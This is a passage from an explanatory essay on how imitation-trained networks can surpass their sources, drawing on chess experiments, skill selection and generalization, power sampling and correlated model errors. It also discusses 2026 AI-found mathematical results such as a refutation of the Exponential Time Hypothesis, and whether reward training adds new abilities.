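Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a chess website that rates players by their results. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, on games from January to October 2023. The first learned from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters giving the moves and the final result. The networks were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and training did not reward them for winning.

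The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. The researchers first had three of its levels play several hundred games on Lichess against programs that imitate human players. Those games gave the levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each network then played 100 games against each level. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outplayed the players they imitated only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players at any temperature.

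To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the network trained on the weakest players had played against Stockfish's level 1. At each of the network's turns, they also sampled moves from it at higher temperatures, and used Stockfish to judge the results.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning after the move | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
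| Move was Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Move was among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The average gain in the chance of winning was only about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it was more than 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably well until they make one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most blunders.

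They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of variety in its data. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random mistakes. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves varied most in games by players rated up to 1000 and least in games by those rated up to 1500.

That fits the explanation but doesn't show that stronger players share more of their errors, because moves also vary less when players make fewer errors. The measure also leaves out many of the positions where blunders happen, because most middle-game positions occur only once.

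Size alone doesn't seem to keep these networks, which play without a board, from getting far beyond 1500. In a later paper, *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the same three networks and a fourth of the same size that had learned from Lichess games with no rating limit. They trained copies of each further on grandmasters' games, and the copies of the fourth network played clearly better than the others. The networks may have differed in other ways, though.

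Newer chess imitators don't provide another clear test of whether a model can outplay the players it imitates. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network on 1.07 billion games by players rated 1800 or higher, and it reached a rating of 1837 by always playing its top-scoring move. But that rating is on Stockfish's scale, so we can't compare it with the players' Lichess ratings. The training data also had no maximum rating, so it included players rated well above 1800.

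Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This is further evidence that low temperatures remove errors, but it isn't another case of transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### Learning from specialists

The proof assumes that everyone answers every situation equally often, but lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, dropped this assumption and others to identify three ways a model can surpass its sources:

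- **Skill denoising** removes errors that differ from person to person, as in the chess experiment.
- **Skill selection** draws on whichever people know the subject.
- **Skill generalization** combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

Skill selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from its predictions scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. If they wrote equally about both fields, it scores 60%, consistent with the proof. If each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, it scores 42%.

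The model therefore benefits when people write mostly about what they know. Cunningham points out that this benefit doesn't extend to every subject, because an imitator that answers questions about water like a hydrologist also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes in an invented world, with about 25,000 people, places and other entities connected by 54,500 facts, so no language model could have learned the facts beforehand. They had simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, write paragraphs about this world. They then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked the models to complete the facts.

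In the denoising test, every expert had random false beliefs. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave the experts different specialties. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even if each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects. But the experts' false beliefs again seem to have been random, so voting may have produced part of this gain.

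### Combining what different people know

Skill generalization was harder. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned both facts might be able to infer the answer.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on the experts' single facts and on up to 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. They then tested the model on combinations that no single expert knew.

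| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple shortcut, such as naming the commonest entity of the right type | 20% |
| Answering directly | 34% |
| Answering directly, after training with more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate fact first | Over 60% |

The model had learned almost all the single facts, so its errors in the direct answers came mostly from failing to combine them. Accuracy rose steadily as the training data included more examples of combined facts. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a network tends to learn the simplest solution that fits its data. Memorizing 80,000 combinations takes more storage than learning 54,500 single facts and a way to combine them, so with enough examples, combining facts becomes the simpler solution.

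Writing down the intermediate fact splits one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert can answer. This supports Leibo and colleagues' idea that a long chain of completions can succeed where a short one fails. It also means that a group's combined text can support conclusions that no member has reached.

Combining specialist networks can also improve chess play. Frisoni and colleagues made copies of one network, trained each copy on the games of a single grandmaster, and joined the best five copies into one model. A learned router chose which copies to use in each position, and using two at a time worked best. Against Stockfish's lowest level, the original network won 54% of the available points, the best single copy 66% and the combined model 69%. Combining copies trained on random mixtures of the same games worked less well, so dividing the games by player helped. But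 the combined model did not surpass the grandmasters, who had an average rating of 2,817 and would easily beat Stockfish's lowest level.

### Favoring whole answers

A chess move takes only a few characters, but an answer to a mathematics problem can take hundreds of words, and the usual temperature setting applies to each word separately. Researchers have recently tried sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains the difference. If p(y|x) is the probability of the complete answer y to question x, the program samples answers in proportion to

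p(y|x)^α

where α is greater than 1.

Suppose a model starts with method A 60% of the time, then reaches one of ten different answers with equal probability. The other 40% of the time it starts with method B, which always leads to the same answer. A low temperature at the first step favors A. But each complete answer from A has a probability of only 6%, compared with 40% for the answer from B. With α = 2, the ten answers from A get a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the answer from B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so the program chooses B's answer 82% of the time.

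With this method, base models in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) solved reasoning problems about as well as models trained with leading reward-based methods, and sometimes better. The base models had no extra training, so they must already have assigned the good answers some probability.

Sharpening can't help if the model favors the wrong answer. In the chess example, lowering the temperature makes the shared error more common. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sharpening works best when the base model is already fairly good at the task. One weaker model solved 43.6% of a set of mathematics problems with a method that followed the sharpened probabilities more closely, and 46.6% with a rougher method.

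### Errors that many sources share

Adding voters doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a tenth of questions are trick questions, and each member is right 30% of the time on those and 70% of the time on the rest. Each member is then right 66% of the time overall. A very large group is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the trick questions, so its accuracy approaches but never exceeds 90%.

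Groups of language models often fail together in this way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

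Choosing the best model for each question can't help when every model gets the question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no method of picking one of their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of the problems, so there is apparently a common reason why every model fails on some of them.

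These models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share more errors than people do, but using a variety of models still helps. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of models discuss questions in four areas, including reviews of machine-learning papers and sports forecasts. Mixed groups made smaller errors after discussion than when the researchers combined their separate answers, while groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

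### Following precedent

If Alice learned equally from everyone like her and samples her actions from what they would do, she will do about as well as they do on average. She can do better by always choosing the most typical action, provided that people make different mistakes. Experienced fire officers usually start with the most typical action. Choosing it doesn't require a utility function, so above-average performance is not evidence that a person or a model calculates value.

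The question "What kind of person am I?" can also help Alice through a form of skill selection. If she answers that she is a careful builder, her network draws on what careful builders do. Zhang and colleagues mention a related method, in which the training data includes how well each attempt went. Users can then prompt the model for a better result than any in the data, much as the sentence "Alice enjoyed her snack" made the better fruit more likely.

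Without such records, a predictor can't tell a good custom from a shared mistake. If 60% of players make one move and 40% make another, it learns the same probabilities whichever move is better. In the village where everyone keeps hiring the same bad builders, asking more neighbors only makes Alice more confident in the wrong choice. The officer at the overpass had a similar problem, since his colleagues had also stopped thinking of ropes as a main rescue tool.

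The chess vote worked because the players were trying to win. If they had all been trying to lose, a low temperature would have made the network better at losing. As with the managers' standard advice, prediction alone doesn't explain why the most common moves were often good.

Low temperatures also make a model less likely to play rare good moves. If one player in 50 finds a brilliant move and the rest choose the same ordinary one, a network trained to imitate them will give the brilliant move a probability of about 2%, and at near-zero temperature it will almost never play it. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Abreu and colleagues likewise don't include the discovery of new skills in their three routes.

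## New mathematics from trained predictors: what reinforcement learning and search add

A network trained to imitate chess players and sampled at a low temperature will almost never play a brilliant move that only one player in 50 finds. Yet in 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, so they can't have copied the solutions. Prediction may explain part of this success, because predicting a text is a different task from writing one.

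### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that networks like GPT-4 are predictors, not imitators, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote a line such as "8633, 89, 97" could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. The network is given 8633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict 89 with confidence.

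If every line uses two different two-digit primes, with the smaller one first, there are 20 candidates for the smaller prime. A network that gives each of them the same probability has a training error of log 20, or about 3.0, while a network that can factor has an error near zero. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still write the list easily, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor the products in a reasonable time.

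Mathematical papers usually state a theorem and then prove it, leaving out months of failed attempts. A network that could predict every line of the proof would have to work out quickly what the author needed those months to find. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of science papers, which depend on the experiment's outcome as well as on the author.

These examples show that predicting text can require more than human ability, but not how much of the task a network learns. During training, the network's error can stay at 3.0 indefinitely if small changes to its weights never lead to a way of factoring. Yudkowsky accepted this and did not expect GPT-4 to factor large numbers.

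Jan Kulveit, who later that year co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the network's task is harder than being a human. He replied that human brains also predict their input, and that predicting all of it perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. A friend of Kulveit's had worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, work that required a predictive model of an enormous number of particle collisions. Most people never attempt this, because brains are limited and have to choose what to predict. Some people do try to predict lottery numbers, but they don't get any better at it just because success would reduce their prediction errors.

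Yudkowsky answered that he was arguing only against the idea that a network trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this idea is wrong, so they mainly disagreed about whether a task's difficulty is a useful guide to the system that learns it. It seems a poor guide, since people and networks both leave most of their prediction task undone.

A good predictor may also have abilities that its output doesn't reveal. Suppose a base model trained on text up to 2025 is given the opening of a paper that claims to settle a famous conjecture. Most such papers contained a mistake, so the most accurate prediction is probably a flawed proof, even if the model could work out a correct one. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play a character's errors without being equally prone to error. Getting new mathematics from the model requires steering it toward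 correct proofs rather than typical ones.

### The 3-SAT result

3-SAT is a puzzle about n on/off switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of all the switches satisfies every rule in a list. Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ settings. The best method known before October 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ settings to check one by one.

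The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that there is a fixed number c above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Each added switch would then multiply the work by at least a fixed factor greater than 1.

Two AI systems refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. The algorithm also counts how many settings satisfy the rules, which is a harder problem. Researchers at Anthropic then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

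OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. The number multiplying n in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks very slowly, though. If C were 1, and with logarithms to base 2, it would be 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and 0.13 for 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ switches. The older method's exponent is about 0.39 × n at every size.

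Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store.

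This rules out finding the algorithm by running many versions of a program and keeping the fastest, a method programmers and coding agents can often use to improve code. Every version would have looked like exhaustive search on any puzzle small enough for a computer to hold, so the useful feedback had to come from judging the mathematical argument.

People could follow the argument, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Computational Complexity. But *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, and that the experts prepared a clearer one before the release. A network that only predicted published papers should have written something closer to one. The unreadable first version is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's system was doing something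 else, though human mathematicians also write drafts that nobody else can read.

### How many problems, and what kind

The 3-SAT result was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

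The systems still fail often. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, or about 9%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. djbinder's figures are similar, with counterexamples making up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

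Many of the proofs reuse human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions deeply creative. This looks like skill generalization, in which a model combines what different people know. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with clever new ideas, and a new combination of existing ideas can count as a new idea.

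Fortnow believes that settling P versus NP, the larger question behind 3-SAT, will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow also admits that he did not imagine in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

### Many attempts and a checker

Search can rescue the rare good ideas that a low temperature removes. If a network finds a correct proof with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

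1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a correct proof, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one. A vote among the attempts would reject the correct proof, but a reliable checker can identify it even if it appears only once. The proof that an ideal imitator can't beat its best source doesn't apply here, because the checker discards most of what the imitator produces.

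Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it is likely to help complete the proof. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps, and the network has a 10% chance of finding each. An attempt at the whole proof would succeed about once in 10 billion tries. If the network could get each good step recognized as soon as it found it, it would need only about 100 tries at single steps. Recognizing a promising step means estimating how likely it is to end in a proof, which resembles the predicted future reward in the dopamine formula. A network might learn to estimate this from mathematicians' remarks about which approaches look promising, or from reward.

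Long reasoning gives a network room to make and revise these estimates. Claude's 14 million tokens are roughly ten million words, and Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October 6 release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Few people have left a written record of that much work on one problem, so a network can't have learned the whole process by copying examples. It could still have learned parts of the process, such as testing a special case or looking for a gap in an argument.

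### Does reward add abilities or draw them out?

The formula that combined Alice's habits with her utilities also describes an ideal form of reward training. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and b is 0.1. A proof that the base model finds once in 1,000 attempts then rises to a probability of 96%, but one it finds once in a billion attempts rises only to 0.002%. In practice, the model would probably never produce the second proof during training, so there would be nothing to reward.

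In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training does more than this. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To see why k matters, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt, while a reward-trained model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Reward-trained model |
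|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and often overtook them when given many attempts. The base models also already gave a fair probability to the trained models' solutions. Reward training had mostly made existing solutions more likely and some others rarer.

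Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the reward-trained model kept its lead. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain their whole result.

Other researchers changed the training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, though on some mathematics tasks the range of problems it could solve narrowed, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of simple operations on text, then rewarded it for combining two of them correctly. The rewarded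 model could then combine more than two, which a model trained to predict correct solutions did not learn to do.

The two sides partly disagree about how many attempts to allow. The softmax formula gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any proof. But if it gave each of a proof's 10,000 tokens a probability of one half, it would write that proof once in about 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts. Training that raised the success rate to one in 100 would have added an ability in any useful sense. Reinforcement learning could raise it gradually, because rewarding success on easy problems changes weights that the network also uses on hard ones.

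### Learned scripts or the pursuit of a goal

Leibo and colleagues could explain the discoveries as scripts plus selection. In their theory, a network facing a new problem first predicts a way of reasoning about it. A network trained on a great deal of mathematics can predict what a good mathematician would try, and a checker keeps whatever works. The Hadza bow may have improved in a similar way. Sauer's reused technique and the low success rate both fit this explanation.

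On the other reading, training for success has given the network a goal. It picks steps that are likely to lead to a proof, even ones no mathematician would take, and continues because it has not yet succeeded. Imitation would not explain this, and the goal might belong to the network rather than to the Assistant it plays. Claude's long unaided search fits this reading, but persistence alone is weak evidence because ordinary software can keep prompting a network to continue.

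Both readings need a standard of success that doesn't come from predicting what people write. It could come from the reward during training, a checker during the search, or the network's own judgment of its work. The discoveries therefore show that systems containing a trained predictor can go beyond human precedent, but not that prediction alone can.

The companies have published too little to show where that standard lies. Anthropic did not say in its statement how it trained the model, whether the 14 million tokens formed one line of reasoning or many parallel ones, or whether Lean guided the search or only confirmed the result. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October 6 results. Only 42% of the October 6 results came with a complete Lean proof, so formal checking of finished proofs probably doesn't explain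 all of them.

A lab could test between the explanations by giving 3-SAT to the base version of the model that solved it. The base model's training text would all predate October 2026, and it would get the same software and checker but many more attempts. If it found the algorithm, learned scripts and selection would be enough to explain the result. If it failed while the reward-trained model succeeded repeatedly, reward would have added something that the search could not supply. The lab could then remove the checker from the reward-trained model's search to see how much of the judging the network had learned to do itself.
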